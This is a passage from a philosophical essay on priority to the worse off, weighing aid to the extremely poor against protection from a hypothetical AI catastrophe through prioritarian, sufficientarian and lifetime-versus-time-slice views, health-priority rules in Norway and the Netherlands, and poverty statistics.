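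The argument has no force when only one person's interests are at stake or when everyone's fates are perfectly correlated. It also doesn't settle the choice between Aid and Protection. A fully informed donor would choose Protection if it was going to prevent a catastrophe and Aid otherwise, but a donor without that information can't tell whether Protection will prevent one.

### The trouble with judging by outcomes

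Critics object that ex post views neglect the separateness of persons, the fact that each person has only their own life to lose. Otsuka and Voorhoeve used the example of Denise and Edmund to make this objection to the priority view. Francis makes another version of it against ex post views that limit aggregation.

He compares three lotteries with 100 million tickets, in which anyone whose ticket comes up dies. In each case we can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from breaking a finger.

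- Ted holds 99 million of the tickets, so he is 99% likely to die. We should stop the lottery, because no number of broken fingers outweighs nearly certain death.
- 99 million people hold one ticket each. Somebody is again 99% likely to die, so ex post views again tell us to stop the lottery and ignore the fingers.
- Bill alone has a ticket, and only one. His risk is lower than the risk of a fatal injury on a single car trip, so we may prevent the broken fingers.

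Bill's risk is the same whether he alone holds a ticket or 98,999,999 other people do too. Francis argues that if the broken fingers count against Bill's claim when he is alone, they should still count when the others join him, because no one's claim has become stronger. Defenders of an ex post view have to say either that other people's danger strengthens Bill's claim, or that there is a strong claim that belongs to no one in the lottery.

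One reply is that the claim belongs to whoever will actually die. Francis answers that if that person is Bill, it would also be Bill when he enters alone with the same ticket, so the broken fingers shouldn't have counted there either. We also can't base a decision on a claim that exists only if a ticket we haven't seen will win.

This isn't a problem for the ex post formula in the table, which multiplies each person's own cut in risk by their own possible gain, so Bill's claim is equally tiny with or without other entrants. The drawback is that the formula adds everything up, so enough broken fingers would outweigh Ted's nearly certain death.

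### Francis's way of combining them

Francis proposes that a claim has three strengths. The first is how much it adds to the total once we count it, and the second is its power to exclude weaker claims from the total. He ties both to the person's expected loss. The third is its resistance to being excluded, which he ties to how bad things could get for the person, however unlikely that outcome is.

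A claim against a tiny risk of death therefore adds little weight and excludes almost no other claims, but no other claim can exclude it. His main case is a choice between saving 100 Texans who will otherwise certainly die and protecting eight million New Yorkers from a one-in-10,000 risk of all dying together. The New Yorkers' claims count because they are claims against death, and they add up to 800 expected deaths, so we should protect New York, even though this will almost certainly save nobody. The case is structured much like Protection, where the risk is also shared.

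The proposal has an awkward consequence. Suppose one randomly chosen Californian will die unless we let everyone in Texas have a migraine. No single Californian has a strong enough claim to exclude the migraines from consideration, so with enough Texans we should prevent the migraines and let the Californian die. The philosopher Joe Horton thinks any theory with this result is inadequate.

Francis replies that we already accept such trades. In-flight entertainment systems make up about 0.003% to 0.01% of the world economy, and air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015. If pollution is proportional to spending, making these systems kills 100 to 330 people a year, yet few of us think that production must stop. If it killed several known people with a rare allergy, many more of us would think so. The estimate is very rough, but his point holds even if production kills only one person.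 The example shows that people react differently to identified victims, though they may also fail to notice statistical ones.

Francis omits priority to the worse off from his theory for simplicity. Adding it would mean deciding which of the three strengths poverty affects. If poverty only made a claim add more to the total, a very poor person's headache would still be irrelevant to a rich person's death. If poverty also made claims harder to exclude, some minor complaints of the very poor might count against the deaths of better-off people, which few prioritarians would want.

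### Multiply, break ties or set a threshold?

Both formulas in effect multiply a person's gain by a weight that depends on their prior welfare. Prior welfare could instead only break ties between equal expected gains, or matter only below some threshold, such as a level of 40. Gains below the threshold might count double, or take absolute priority over any gains above it.

To compare these rules, suppose we can give a better-off person a one-in-a-million chance of being saved from early death, which would be a gain of 32. The table shows how likely a very poor person's gain of 20 must be for their claim to be just as strong.

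| How prior welfare counts | Chance the very poor person needs |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 1.6 in a million |
| Only to break ties | 1.6 in a million, and poverty then decides |
| As a multiplier (square root, ex ante) | about 1.07 in a million |
| As a multiplier (square root, ex post) | 1 in a million |
| Gains below 40 count double | 0.8 in a million |
| Gains below 40 have absolute priority | any chance at all is enough to win |

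Using priority to the worse off only to break ties is too weak to express what prioritarians believe. Exact ties are rare, and in the family example Ann would gain 10 and Ben only 9, so Ben's disability would not affect the decision.

Multiplying gains by a weight for poverty can make up for a smaller gain or a smaller chance, but only in proportion to the weight. On the ex post rule with the square root, a unit of the very poor person's gain counts 1.6 times as much as a unit of the better-off person's. A weight of that size makes little difference to a gain that is large but very unlikely. A one-in-a-million chance of gaining 20 units has an expected value of 0.00002 units, so it would need a weight of 50,000 to match a certain gain of one unit for somebody else. No moderate weighting comes close to 50,000, though how steep the weighting should be is a separate question.

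With a threshold, the result depends heavily on where it is set and whether we apply it to prospects or outcomes. If gains below 60 count double, a better-off person who might die at 49 is below the threshold when we look at outcomes (ex post). Eleven units of their gain then count twice, so the gain is worth 43 and again outweighs the very poor person's 40. When we look at prospects (ex ante), a one-in-a-million risk leaves the better-off person's expected level at almost 81, far above the threshold, so their gain is still worth 32.

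Of these rules, only absolute priority can make probability irrelevant when comparing the claims of rich and poor. With the line at 40, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a very poor person would outrank the certainty of saving a better-off one, which is very hard to believe. A donor who followed this rule and added up claims would choose Aid, because it averts more expected deaths among the very poor. The better-off people whom Protection might save would affect the choice only if the two options did equally well for the very poor.

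## Is it more urgent to help the deprived or to protect those who would lose most?

In a hospital, "urgent" usually means that help has to come soon. Solberg, Barra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Severity as a moral qualifier of malady* that a frostbitten finger is urgent, because the patient may lose the finger if treatment is delayed, while the nerve disease ALS is very severe but not urgent. Moral philosophers more often use the word for the strength of a person's claim to help, regardless of how soon the help is needed. A claim can be strong because the person is already badly off or because they stand to lose a lot, and one can be true without the other. A man with a painful, incurable illness to whom we can offer only a softer pillow is badly off, but he has little to gain or lose from our help. A healthy, contented woman about to step in front of a bus stands to lose a great deal,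 though she isn't deprived.

Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, argued that we judge urgency by an objective standard of what kind of interest is at stake, rather than by how strongly people want something. In his example, quoted in Nagel's *The Justification of Equality*, a man would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god, yet his claim to help with the monument is weaker than a claim to help with getting enough to eat. Scanlon conceded that the reasons for using such a standard seem inconclusive and possibly circular. Still, if the better-off person in the running example loses 12 units more than the very poor person because of foreign holidays and good restaurants, those 12 units may not make the death any more urgent to prevent.

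Nagel based urgency first on deprivation, giving priority to people whose overall life prospects are worst. But he found it implausible that every improvement for the worse off, however slight, should come first, and he gave more urgency to large improvements somewhat higher up the scale than to very small ones lower down. When a questioner in a 1979 *Panel Discussion* suggested that the term "urgent" might beg the question, Nagel agreed that it was hard to define and offered a different test. He said urgent needs are the things people require to pursue any aims at all, such as medical care when they are ill. By that test, staying alive is an urgent need for both rich and poor people.

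Roughly, Frances Kamm uses "need" for how badly a person's whole life has gone and "urgency" for how badly off they are at a given time. Some writers on health care take "need" to mean how badly off a patient is, and others take it to mean how much the patient can benefit. *Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion* mentions a third reading that includes both. On an account that Solberg and colleagues discuss, a patient in terrible pain that nobody can relieve has no need for health care. Similarly, in the running example, deprivation can strengthen a very poor person's claim to something that would help them, but it can't create a claim if nothing would help.

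### Weighing one death against another

According to Solberg and colleagues, most philosophers who write about the badness of death think that death harms people by depriving them of the life they would otherwise have had. By that standard, the better-off person in the running example has the stronger claim, whereas the very poor person has the stronger claim if we go by how deprived each person is now.

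Which is more urgent depends on how steeply moral weight falls as well-being rises. *Risk, Death, and Well-Being* (Adler 2025) applies a formula named after the economist Anthony Atkinson to policies on deadly risks. The formula gives a unit of well-being at level *w* a weight of 1/*w*^γ, where γ is the priority parameter. When γ is 0, every unit has the same weight. When γ is 0.5, the formula gives the square-root weights that produced a tie between the two people, and when γ is 1, it gives logarithmic weights.

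| Weights | γ | Very poor person's death | Better-off person's death | Stronger claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (no priority) | 0 | 36 − 16 = 20 | 81 − 49 = 32 | Better-off, by 1.6 to 1 |
| Square root | 0.5 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 9 − 7 = 2 | Neither |
| Logarithmic | 1 | ln 36 − ln 16 ≈ 0.81 | ln 81 − ln 49 ≈ 0.50 | Very poor, by 1.6 to 1 |

(We can compare the figures only within a row, because each row has its own scale.)

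With square-root weights, a unit at the very poor person's lowest level, 16, counts 2.25 times as much as a unit at the better-off person's highest, 81. With logarithmic weights, it counts about five times as much. That is quite a lot of priority, but the very poor person's death is only 1.6 times as important to prevent, because that person loses fewer units by dying.

Using logarithms means comparing proportions. Early death takes away 56% of the very poor person's lifetime level and 40% of the better-off person's, so the very poor person has priority. But by the same logic, going from 1 to 2 is as important as going from 40 to 80. Also, a baby who dies at birth has a lifetime level of about 0, and a logarithm falls without limit as the level approaches 0, so preventing that one death could outweigh saving any number of adults. Anyone who uses logarithms therefore needs a way to handle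 very low levels.

Many people seem to give even more priority than this. *Prioriteit voor patiënten met een lage levenskwaliteit!* (Voorhoeve, 2010) describes a Norwegian survey about patients with impaired mobility, whose health was rated from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). Respondents generally thought it more important to raise a patient from 3/7 to 4/7 than to raise another from 5/7 to full health, although the second gain is twice as large. If we take the scale at face value, neither square-root nor logarithmic weights give that answer. That answer requires a γ of about 1.3 or more, which in the running example would make preventing the very poor person's death more than twice as important as preventing the better-off person's.

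That inference is shaky, because the survey was about health, not whole lives, and the respondents may have disliked leaving one patient so far behind another. Voorhoeve also accepts that a popular judgement needn't be correct. The survey still suggests that logarithmic weights aren't extreme.

### Having enough

Other philosophers think what matters is whether people have enough. On this view, called sufficientarianism or sufficientism, people below some sufficient level of well-being come first. Nagel was sympathetic to something like it in the 1979 discussion. He saw no problem of equality in a society where incomes ranged from $50,000 to $500,000 a year, because nobody would be seriously deprived.

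Voorhoeve (2020), in *Healthy Nails versus Long Lives*, mentions a strict version that gives gains below the line absolute priority over gains above it. This invites the main objection to the view. Suppose the line is at 40 units of lifetime well-being, and we can either raise one very poor person from 36 to 37 or save the life of a better-off person who would otherwise die at 49. The strict version requires us to provide the extra unit, even if we could instead save all 7.2 billion better-off people. Roger Crisp, who defends a view of this kind, doesn't give priority to trivial benefits. But one unit may not be trivial, and it is still hard to see why the step from 39 to 40 should matter incomparably more than the step from 40 to 41.

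It is also unclear whether the victims of a catastrophe fall below the line. A very poor person who dies at 16 surely does. If we draw the line to pick out deprived lives, a better-off person who dies at 49 is probably above it. But someone might say that a person who dies at 30 hasn't had enough, however comfortable those years were. Accepting this view would raise the line, which can change the recommendation.

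The table applies two rules to final outcomes weighted by their probability. The first adds up gains below the line and counts anything else only if those totals are equal. The second is cruder and only minimizes the number of people below the line.

| Line | Gains below the line come first | Fewest people below the line |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Aid (14,000 units against 11,200) | Aid (1,000 people against 800) |
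| 40 | Aid (20,000 units against 16,000) | No difference |
| 50 | Protection (23,200 units against 20,000) | Protection (7,200 people against none) |

With the line at 50, only one of the 32 units that a better-off victim loses is below it. But Protection averts 7,200 expected deaths among the better-off, so those single units are enough to reverse the result. Under the first rule, the result reverses at a line of about 49.6, and nobody could claim to know so precisely where "enough" begins.

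The second rule does even worse. With the line at 40, very poor people are below it whether or not they die early, and better-off people are above it either way, so killing everyone alive would not increase the number of people without enough. With the line at 50, saving very poor people from malaria counts for nothing, because they wouldn't have enough even if they survived. Few sufficientarians would accept either result. To avoid both, they would have to care about how far below the line people are and about losses above it, which would bring their view much closer to ordinary prioritarianism.

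### Shortfall in Norway and the Netherlands

Health systems have to turn these ideas into rules. They usually measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health or its equivalent. Voorhoeve explained in 2010 that the body approving treatments in England and Wales generally accepted a cost of up to £20,000 or £30,000 per QALY, with little regard to how badly off the patients were. Norway and the Netherlands pay more when a condition is severe, but they measure severity in different ways.

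Absolute shortfall, which Norway adopted in 2016, is the number of healthy years a patient stands to lose from a condition. Proportional shortfall, the Dutch measure, is the share of the patient's remaining healthy years that the condition would take away. If one patient will lose 20 of their 40 remaining healthy years and another will lose all 8 of theirs, the first patient's condition is more severe by Norway's measure (20 years against 8), while the second's is more severe by the Dutch measure (100% against 50%).

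Neither measure considers how well the patient's life has gone so far. *Why Health-Related Inequalities Matter and Which Ones Do* (Voorhoeve, 2020) describes an earlier proposal by a Norwegian committee that did, by letting a healthy year cost up to three times as much if it went to someone whose lifetime health was poor. That proposal gave priority to the deprived, while absolute shortfall, despite its name, gives priority to those who would lose most.

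The Dutch measure goes back to a 2006 proposal by the Council for Public Health and Health Care. The Council proposed a maximum price per QALY of €80,000 multiplied by the shortfall, so treatment for someone who would otherwise die immediately could cost up to €80,000 per QALY. The government rejected the plan, but a later coalition endorsed it in outline in 2012.

Voorhoeve agreed with the Council that severity should count but thought its formula prioritised the wrong people. He imagined two patients who become impaired at 30, Christine severely and Björn moderately. Without treatment, Christine will have about 52 QALYs over her life and Björn about 66. With a full cure, each would have 80. Voorhoeve thinks paying more for Christine's first 14 extra QALYs is justified, because she is worse off than Björn until she reaches 66. Her next 14 take her from 66 to 80, the same improvement Björn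 would get, but the Dutch formula allows about €45,700 for each of those QALYs if they go to Christine and only €22,900 if they go to Björn. In effect, it sets the weight by how badly off a person is without treatment and applies that weight to the whole gain. Prioritarians avoid this problem because the weight they give to further gains falls as a person becomes better off.

In Voorhoeve's other case, a man will die at 20 and a woman at 72, and a treatment would give either of them eight more healthy years. Both would otherwise lose all their remaining healthy years, so both score 1 and the formula allows €640,000 for each. Voorhoeve thinks the man's claim is stronger because he has had far fewer good years.

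He suggests a price that starts at €120,000 and falls by €1,000 for every QALY a person has already had. These figures are only illustrative, but if we treat the units in the running example as healthy years, saving the very poor person would be worth up to €1.88 million and saving the better-off person up to €1.76 million. The very poor person would therefore have slightly higher priority, despite gaining less.

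An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would raise the second of Voorhoeve's problems on the largest possible scale. Each victim would lose all their remaining healthy years, so everyone, rich or poor, would have a proportional shortfall of 1. Equal weights don't affect the comparison, so preventing the better-off person's death is again 1.6 times as important, as in the first row of the earlier table. The deaths that bednets avert also score 1, so the Dutch measure gives Aid no advantage over Protection on account of poverty. Protection keeps the roughly twelvefold lead in total well-being that it had without any priority to the worse off.

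Absolute shortfall would make things worse for the very poor. If we compare each person with their own prospects, a better-off victim loses 32 healthy years and a very poor one loses 20, so the better-off person has both the larger gain from survival and the larger weight. Comparing everybody with the same long and healthy life would avoid this, but two people who died at the same age after equally healthy lives would then have the same shortfall, even if one of them had been very poor. These rules were made for patients within one rich country, where differences in background are smaller, so it isn't very surprising that they work badly for the whole world.

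The Council also wanted to exclude conditions with a burden below 0.1 from public funding. Its rule concerns the burden of a disease on those who have it, so a death counts as the maximum burden whether the risk was one in a million or, as with malaria in this example, 1%. If the rule measured burden by each person's prospects instead, both risks would fall far below 0.1, and most vaccines would be excluded.

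### Comparing death with a higher income

Aid can also benefit people who would survive without it. Suppose a cash grant would raise one such person, who is very poor, from 36 to 38. The table shows how many of these grants it takes to match preventing one early death.

| Weights | To match a very poor person's death | To match a better-off person's death |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 16 |
| Square root | about 12 | about 12 |
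| Logarithmic | about 15 | about 9 |

As priority to the worse off gets steeper, the grant becomes more valuable relative to saving the better-off person's life but less valuable relative to saving the very poor person's. This is because the grant raises well-being from 36 units, whereas saving a very poor person's life raises it from 16, where each unit has the greatest weight. Someone who cares strongly about the worst off therefore has a reason to fund bednets before cash grants, if both cost the same per unit of well-being. Even with logarithmic weights, a grant would have to raise one very poor person's well-being by about 23.5 units to match saving a better-off person's life, which is more than the very poor person would lose by dying early.

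The Dutch proposal likewise makes lesser benefits count for less when the alternative is saving a life. By the estimates in *Healthy Nails versus Long Lives*, a 20-year-old loses 18 healthy years over a lifetime to paraplegia and 60 to death. If we simply counted years, curing four people of paraplegia would be better than saving one life. But the Council puts a lower price on each year when the condition is less severe, so it would take 12 cures to outweigh saving one life.

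These comparisons are between benefits people actually receive. A grant is nearly certain to help, while a bednet in the running example has a 1% chance of saving the person who gets it. If no one's benefits get extra weight, the grant is worth 2 units to its recipient and the bednet is worth 0.2 in expectation. Although only the bednet might save a very poor person's life, the cash gives them a claim ten times as strong if we judge by prospects.

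## Is a person badly off over a whole life or at a given time?

The well-being levels in the running example measure how a whole life goes. But when people call a family badly off, they often mean that it is short of food or money now. A person can be badly off in one way and not the other, so anyone who gives priority to the worse off has to decide which period of a life to look at.

On the lifetime view, how badly off a person is depends on their whole life, from birth to death. On the time-slice view, it depends on how their life is going at a particular time, which could be a moment, a year or a decade. On the forward-looking view, it depends only on the rest of their life.

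In one example, a poor 60-year-old gains half a unit of well-being a year and would live to 70, while an affluent 5-year-old gains one unit a year and would live to 80.

| | Poor 60-year-old | Affluent 5-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being this year | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rest of life | 5 | 75 |
| Whole life, if both survive | 35 | 80 |
| Whole life, if both die now | 30 | 5 |

The older person is worse off now, has less to look forward to, and will have had the worse life if both survive. But if both die now, the child's life will have gone much worse.

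The forward-looking view seems the least plausible of the three as a measure of who is badly off. It implies that a rich 90-year-old with two good years left is worse off than the poor 60-year-old, because it ignores past comfort. The Dutch and Norwegian rules on severity ignore it too. Choosing between the other two views is much harder.

### Hardship now

Dennis McKerlie imagines a city where old people live in miserable retirement homes while younger people flourish in comfortable apartments. Everyone lives in the apartments first and the homes later, so nobody is worse off than anybody else over their whole life. Yet something seems wrong with the city.

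One explanation is that the city is imprudent. The philosopher Norman Daniels proposed that society should divide resources between age groups as a prudent person would divide them over her own life. McKerlie, in *Justice and the Elderly*, objects that a prudent person might set aside very little for extreme old age, because she may not live that long and it is expensive to do much for someone who is very old and very ill. If we reason the same way about different people, we will help a happy young person before a miserable old one whenever the young person would gain more. McKerlie thinks the old person's misery is a reason to help them even then. He adds this concern for present hardship to the lifetime view, and concedes that reasons based on whole lives will often be stronger.

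This argument does not depend on old age. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of McKerlie's *Justice between the Young and the Old* objects that if low well-being is what matters, a poor old person has no better claim than an equally poor young one. That is awkward for a theory of justice between age groups, but it makes the argument easier to apply to extreme poverty, which affects people of every age.

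Segall goes further than McKerlie and argues that priority should go only to those who are worse off at a given time, while equality should concern only whole lives. He relies partly on the idea that priority applies within one person's life as well as between people. The usual priority view already gives extra weight to the worse of a person's possible futures, so it is fair to ask why it shouldn't do the same for the worse periods of that person's life.

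### Adler's case for whole lives

Adler has two main objections to judging how badly off people are moment by moment. First, many of the things that make a life go well take time. Suppose Ahmed is adopting a goal at some moment, and in another possible life he is working towards a different goal at that moment. We can't tell which moment is better for him without knowing how the two projects turn out. If we let later success count towards earlier moments, a pianist's triumphant concert would make her better off during the weeks of hard practice before it, which is strange.

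This objection is weakest for the hardships that aid relieves, such as hunger and pain, because they are bad when they happen. Adler accepts that theories counting only momentary pleasures and pains avoid the problem.

His second objection is about fairness. If Keith gives something up now to gain more later, he has no complaint of unfairness, but he may have one if Jarrell gets the gain instead. Someone who gives priority only to worse moments has to treat the two cases alike if the levels and amounts are the same. They also have to ignore how the rest of Keith's and Jarrell's lives have gone. I find this persuasive against Segall's position but less so against McKerlie's, which also looks at whole lives.

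A related objection, by Andrić and Herlitz, also counts against some mixed views. Suppose a student can have 4 units of well-being in each of two years, or wait and have 1 in the first and 8 in the second. Waiting gives her 9 units instead of 8 and harms nobody. But if we apply square-root weights to each year separately, waiting scores about 3.8 and not waiting scores 4, so waiting ranks as the worse outcome. Cato and Hirose (2024) respond to this objection in *Timeslice Prioritarianism, Prudence, and Weak Pareto* and call the principles behind it only "purportedly uncontroversial".

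Adler's ex post prioritarianism has a similar problem, because it can favour a policy that gives everyone worse prospects, as in the case of sending Cathy to the city. He can reply that his view overrides people's interests only under uncertainty, whereas the student's patience is certain to make her life better.

If we compare people at a given time, we must also decide how long a time slice should be. McKerlie considers people between 65 and 85, half of whom are poor for the first decade and rich for the second, while the others have the reverse. The two groups are unequal in each decade but equal over the full twenty years. If we keep lengthening the period, we end up with the lifetime view. Adler considers dividing lives into psychologically unified stages instead, but these can overlap. For example, ages 21 to 25 may form one stage and ages 22 to 26 another.

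Adler still has to explain why present hardship seems to matter so much. In another of McKerlie's examples, immigrants who fled terrible poverty now own shops in a poor neighbourhood. Their lives as a whole may have been worse than those of the local residents, but the residents are the ones who are poor now, and McKerlie thinks their present poverty is a reason to help them.

Adler answers that resources usually do more for the lifetime well-being of people who currently have less. In his example, Kim and Leia both have lifetime levels of 30, but Kim has 9 units of some good in the current period and Leia has 25. Well-being rises with the square root of the good, so 10 more units would raise Kim's lifetime level by 1.36, while 15 more would raise Leia's by only 1.32. So we should help Kim, even though the lifetime view gives her no priority over Leia. The same reasoning applies to pain if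 relieving severe pain raises lifetime well-being more than relieving an equal amount of mild pain.

This explains much, but not all, of the appeal of helping people who are poor now, and Adler claims only that it works to some extent. If a resident and a shopkeeper would gain the same amount of well-being, the lifetime view favours the shopkeeper, whose life has been worse. McKerlie would still see some reason to help the resident.

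Parfit also worried that the psychological links between distant parts of a life can be weak. If a man barely feels connected to his happy childhood, it may seem odd to say that those years make up for his misery now. Adler replies that the man can still recognise those years as his own, and that a measure of lifetime well-being could score a life lower for having so little psychological unity.

### Adding up the years

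The lifetime view leaves open how to combine the parts of a life into a figure for the whole. Ottersen, Mæstad and Norheim (2014), in *Lifetime QALY prioritarianism in priority setting*, examine a principle that gives priority to people with the fewest QALYs over their whole lives, and the trade-off between this principle and maximizing health.

In *Against lifetime QALY prioritarianism*, Herlitz objects to this principle's assumption that a period in a given state of health always adds the same amount to how well off someone is, regardless of their health at other times and of other people's health. For instance, a person who lives forty years at 0.75 of full health has 30 QALYs, and so does a person who lives twenty years in full health and then twenty at 0.5, but it isn't obvious that they are equally badly off. Herlitz thinks prioritarians should consider how health is distributed both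 within lives and between them before deciding who is worse off.

This is mainly an objection to simple addition, and a defender of the lifetime view can accept much of it. Adler doesn't require lifetime well-being to be the sum of how well each year goes. But the objection does cast doubt on the figures for the 60-year-old and the child, which come from adding up years. If decades of unbroken hardship are worse than their sum suggests, the 60-year-old's life has gone less well than a score of 30 implies.

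### What a catastrophe does on each view

On the lifetime view, an AI catastrophe would make many people who are now well off count as badly off. In the running example, the affluent child would end up at 5, well below the 16 of the typical very poor person who dies early. If we judge ex post, by how people end up, we give a lot of extra weight to the lowest part of the child's possible gain.

The table compares the child's claim to protection with the older person's, using square-root weights wherever priority applies. It assumes the risk is tiny and equal for both, and leaves out the size of the risk because it doesn't affect the ratios.

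| How we judge who is worse off | Older person's claim | Child's claim | Child's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No priority | 5 | 75 | 15 to 1 |
| Whole life, ex post | √35 − √30 ≈ 0.44 | √80 − √5 ≈ 6.71 | about 15.3 to 1 |
| Whole life, ex ante | 5 ÷ (2√35) ≈ 0.42 | 75 ÷ (2√80) ≈ 4.19 | about 9.9 to 1 |
| Each year separately | 10 × √0.5 ≈ 7.1 | 75 × √1 = 75 | about 10.6 to 1 |
| Rest of life | √5 ≈ 2.24 | √75 ≈ 8.66 | about 3.9 to 1 |

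Priority to the worse off usually helps the poorer person. But if we take the lifetime view and judge ex post, it slightly strengthens the affluent child's claim. With logarithmic weights, the child's advantage grows to 18 to 1. If we instead judge ex ante, by each person's prospects, priority reduces the child's advantage, because the child will almost certainly reach 80.

The time-slice view also reduces it. A child who dies at five has lost 75 good years but was never badly off while alive, so this view has no hardship to give priority to. It gives each unit in the poor person's remaining years about 1.4 times as much weight as a unit in the child's.

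This matters for Protection because the running example uses one typical better-off person, who dies at 49, to represent people of all ages. Suppose half of the better-off are old and would lose nothing by dying, while the other half are young and would fall from 81 to 17. The average loss is still 32, but on the lifetime view, judged ex post with square-root weights, preventing the average better-off death is now worth 2.44 instead of 2. Using a single typical person therefore understates the case for Protection. It may understate the case for Aid even more, depending on the ages of the people Aid saves.

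### The deaths of small children

The typical very poor person in the running example has half a unit of well-being a year and would die at 32 instead of 72. But many of the people bednets save are small children. Voorhoeve, who measures how badly off people are over their whole lives, concludes that help for the poorest countries should give high priority to preventing early deaths and lifelong disabilities, for instance through bednets and skilled care at birth.

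If a death is as bad as the difference between the life someone has and the longer life they would have had, babies lose the most. According to Millum, standard measures of population health, such as QALYs, compare deaths this way. A very poor baby who dies at age one has had 0.5 units and loses 35.5, while the 32-year-old loses 20. With square-root weights on whole lives, judged ex post, the baby's claim is about 2.6 times as strong as the adult's.

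In *Early Death and Later Suffering*, McMahan thinks this view is badly wrong about deaths at the start of life. It implies that the worst time to die is immediately after we begin to exist, which he thinks is when the fetal brain becomes capable of consciousness. He doubts that death could be worse for a fetus 28 weeks after conception than for a teenager. He also thinks it would be a "terrible mistake" to save some very premature babies instead of a larger number of ten-year-olds.

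On McMahan's own account, how bad death is for the victim depends on how much good life they lose and how strongly they are connected to that future by things such as memory, character and desires. A fetus has almost no such connections, so it has only a weak interest in surviving, even though it stands to lose a whole life. McMahan calls an interest measured this way a time-relative interest.

John Broome objects that, from his present point of view, dying as a baby would have been a great loss to him. McMahan replies that a baby who dies never becomes an adult with that point of view. Broome also thinks that an account of how bad death is should follow from an account of how good lives are. McMahan rejects this because his account concerns what it is rational to care about for an individual's sake at a given time. This is coherent, but it makes his account hard to combine with prioritarian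 formulas, which compare outcomes by how well whole lives go.

McMahan's account has an uncomfortable implication for aid. He thinks injuring a fetus can be seriously wrong because the person it becomes will have strong interests that the injury frustrates. By the same reasoning, preventing a lifelong disability in a baby should count in full, while preventing the baby's death counts for less. If it counts for much less, protecting babies from a serious disability could be more important than saving their lives.

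Millum and several colleagues, whom Adler quotes, turn the idea into a calculation by multiplying the good life lost by a fraction that represents the victim's connection to it. The fraction is 1 for most adults. If it were 0.3 for a one-year-old, the very poor baby's loss would count as about 10.7, roughly half the adult's. The baby's claim would be weaker than the adult's at any fraction below about 0.56. Millum and colleagues see little basis for a discount after age five, when children normally have lasting memories and may fear death, so the affluent 5-year-old's claim would keep its full strength.

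Adler asks whether the lifetime view can also put older children first. Suppose we can save either Ike, who is one, or Ollie, who is ten, and their lives would be equally good at each age. If either would gain 30 more years, a lifetime view can favour Ollie, for example because later years are better than early ones. But if either would live to 70, it has to favour Ike, because the child we save gets a full life either way, and it is better for the other to have died at ten than at one.

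To avoid this result, we could start counting lifetime well-being at a later age, such as five, and count earlier pleasures and pains separately. One reason to do so is that a painful infancy that nobody remembers hardly seems to strengthen a 50-year-old's claim to help. But someone who dies before five then has no lifetime level, so saving a baby resembles adding a new person to the population. The value of saving the baby therefore depends on the critical level, which is the level of well-being a new life must reach before adding it makes the world better.

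If we count from age five, the very poor baby and the 32-year-old would both reach 33.5 if saved, and the adult would have 13.5 if not. If we ignore the baby's early pleasures and pains, the adult comes first whenever the critical level is above 13.5, however much priority we give to the worse off. If it is above 33.5, saving the very poor baby makes the world worse, even though the child would have a life worth living. Saving an affluent baby, who would reach 76, could still make the world better. Adler accepts that his proposal can count against saving a baby who would have a good life, but thinks this is no harder to believe than the critical-level approach in general. It seems harder to me, because the baby already exists, and because the proposal counts against saving the babies who would be worst off. With a critical level of zero, the baby comes first again. Adler doesn't choose between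 these approaches.

| How we count the deaths | Very poor baby, aged 1 | Very poor adult, aged 32 | Baby's claim compared with adult's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life lost, no priority | 35.5 | 20 | 1.8 times |
| Whole lives, ex post, square root | 5.29 | 2 | 2.6 times |
| Each year separately, square root | 50.2 | 28.3 | 1.8 times |
| Time-relative interests, fraction 0.3, no priority | 10.7 | 20 | 0.5 times |
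| Life from age 5, critical level 20, square root | 1.32 | 2.11 | 0.6 times |

Millum, in *Putting a Number on the Harm of Death*, stresses that donors to global health already face hard choices about how to spend scarce money. If most of the people Aid saves are small children, the claims behind it could be more than twice as strong as the running example suggests, or only about half as strong, depending on how we count their deaths. Protection would save babies too, but they are a small share of everyone alive, so how we count their deaths affects the claims behind it much less.

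## How much worse off are people in extreme poverty?

The well-being levels in the running example, 36 for a very poor person who survives and 81 for a better-off one, are assumptions. Statistics on consumption and lifespan can help us judge whether a gap of that size is realistic. But we first have to decide how to estimate well-being from them, and those decisions affect the answer more than any dispute over the statistics.

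### What the statistics measure

The World Bank sets the line for extreme poverty at $3.00 per person per day. This figure already accounts for lower prices in poor countries, so a person living at the line can buy each day roughly what $3 would have bought in the United States in 2021.

The World Bank raised its extreme poverty line from $2.15 to $3.00 a day in June 2025. According to its *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025), the new line is based on the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries, converted into international dollars. The median was Burkina Faso's, at $3.04, which was rounded to the nearest ten cents. Together with new price and survey data, the higher line raised the estimated number of people in extreme poverty in 2022 from 713 million to 838 million, although nobody had become poorer. Our World in Data explains that the count depends on both the distribution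 of income and the threshold, and both had changed. Better surveys recorded more consumption in poor households, but low-income countries had also used better surveys to set higher national lines.

The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) gives the latest count of people in extreme poverty, 811 million in 2026. The UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* gives 826 million for the same year. Between March and September, the World Bank cut its own estimate for 2024 by 22.5 million, which is more than the difference between these two figures. The running example's 800 million is close to both.

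On average, people in extreme poverty live on much less than the poverty line. The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* estimates their average consumption at $1.95 a day, compared with $22 for the average person worldwide. Since 1990 the worldwide average has grown by about 70%, but the average among the extremely poor has grown by only 10%. The World Bank also counts 3.7 billion people living on less than $8.30 a day, so about 2.9 billion of the people whom the running example calls better-off are poor by the standards of upper-middle-income countries.

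The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) measures poverty by ten kinds of household deprivation in health, education and living standards, rather than by income. It counts people as poor if their household's deprivations carry at least a third of the total weight. By this standard, UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) finds that 1.2 billion of the 6.3 billion people in 108 countries are poor, and that more than half of the poor are children. The number of poor people has risen by 51.5 million since the previous update, the first increase since the index began in 2010. Population growth explains part of the rise, according to UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026).

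The index is better for finding deprived households than for measuring how badly off they are. A child's death in the family within the past five years has a weight of one-sixth, the same as cooking with wood, having no electricity and having no decent toilet combined. The death alone would not be enough for the household to be classed as poor.

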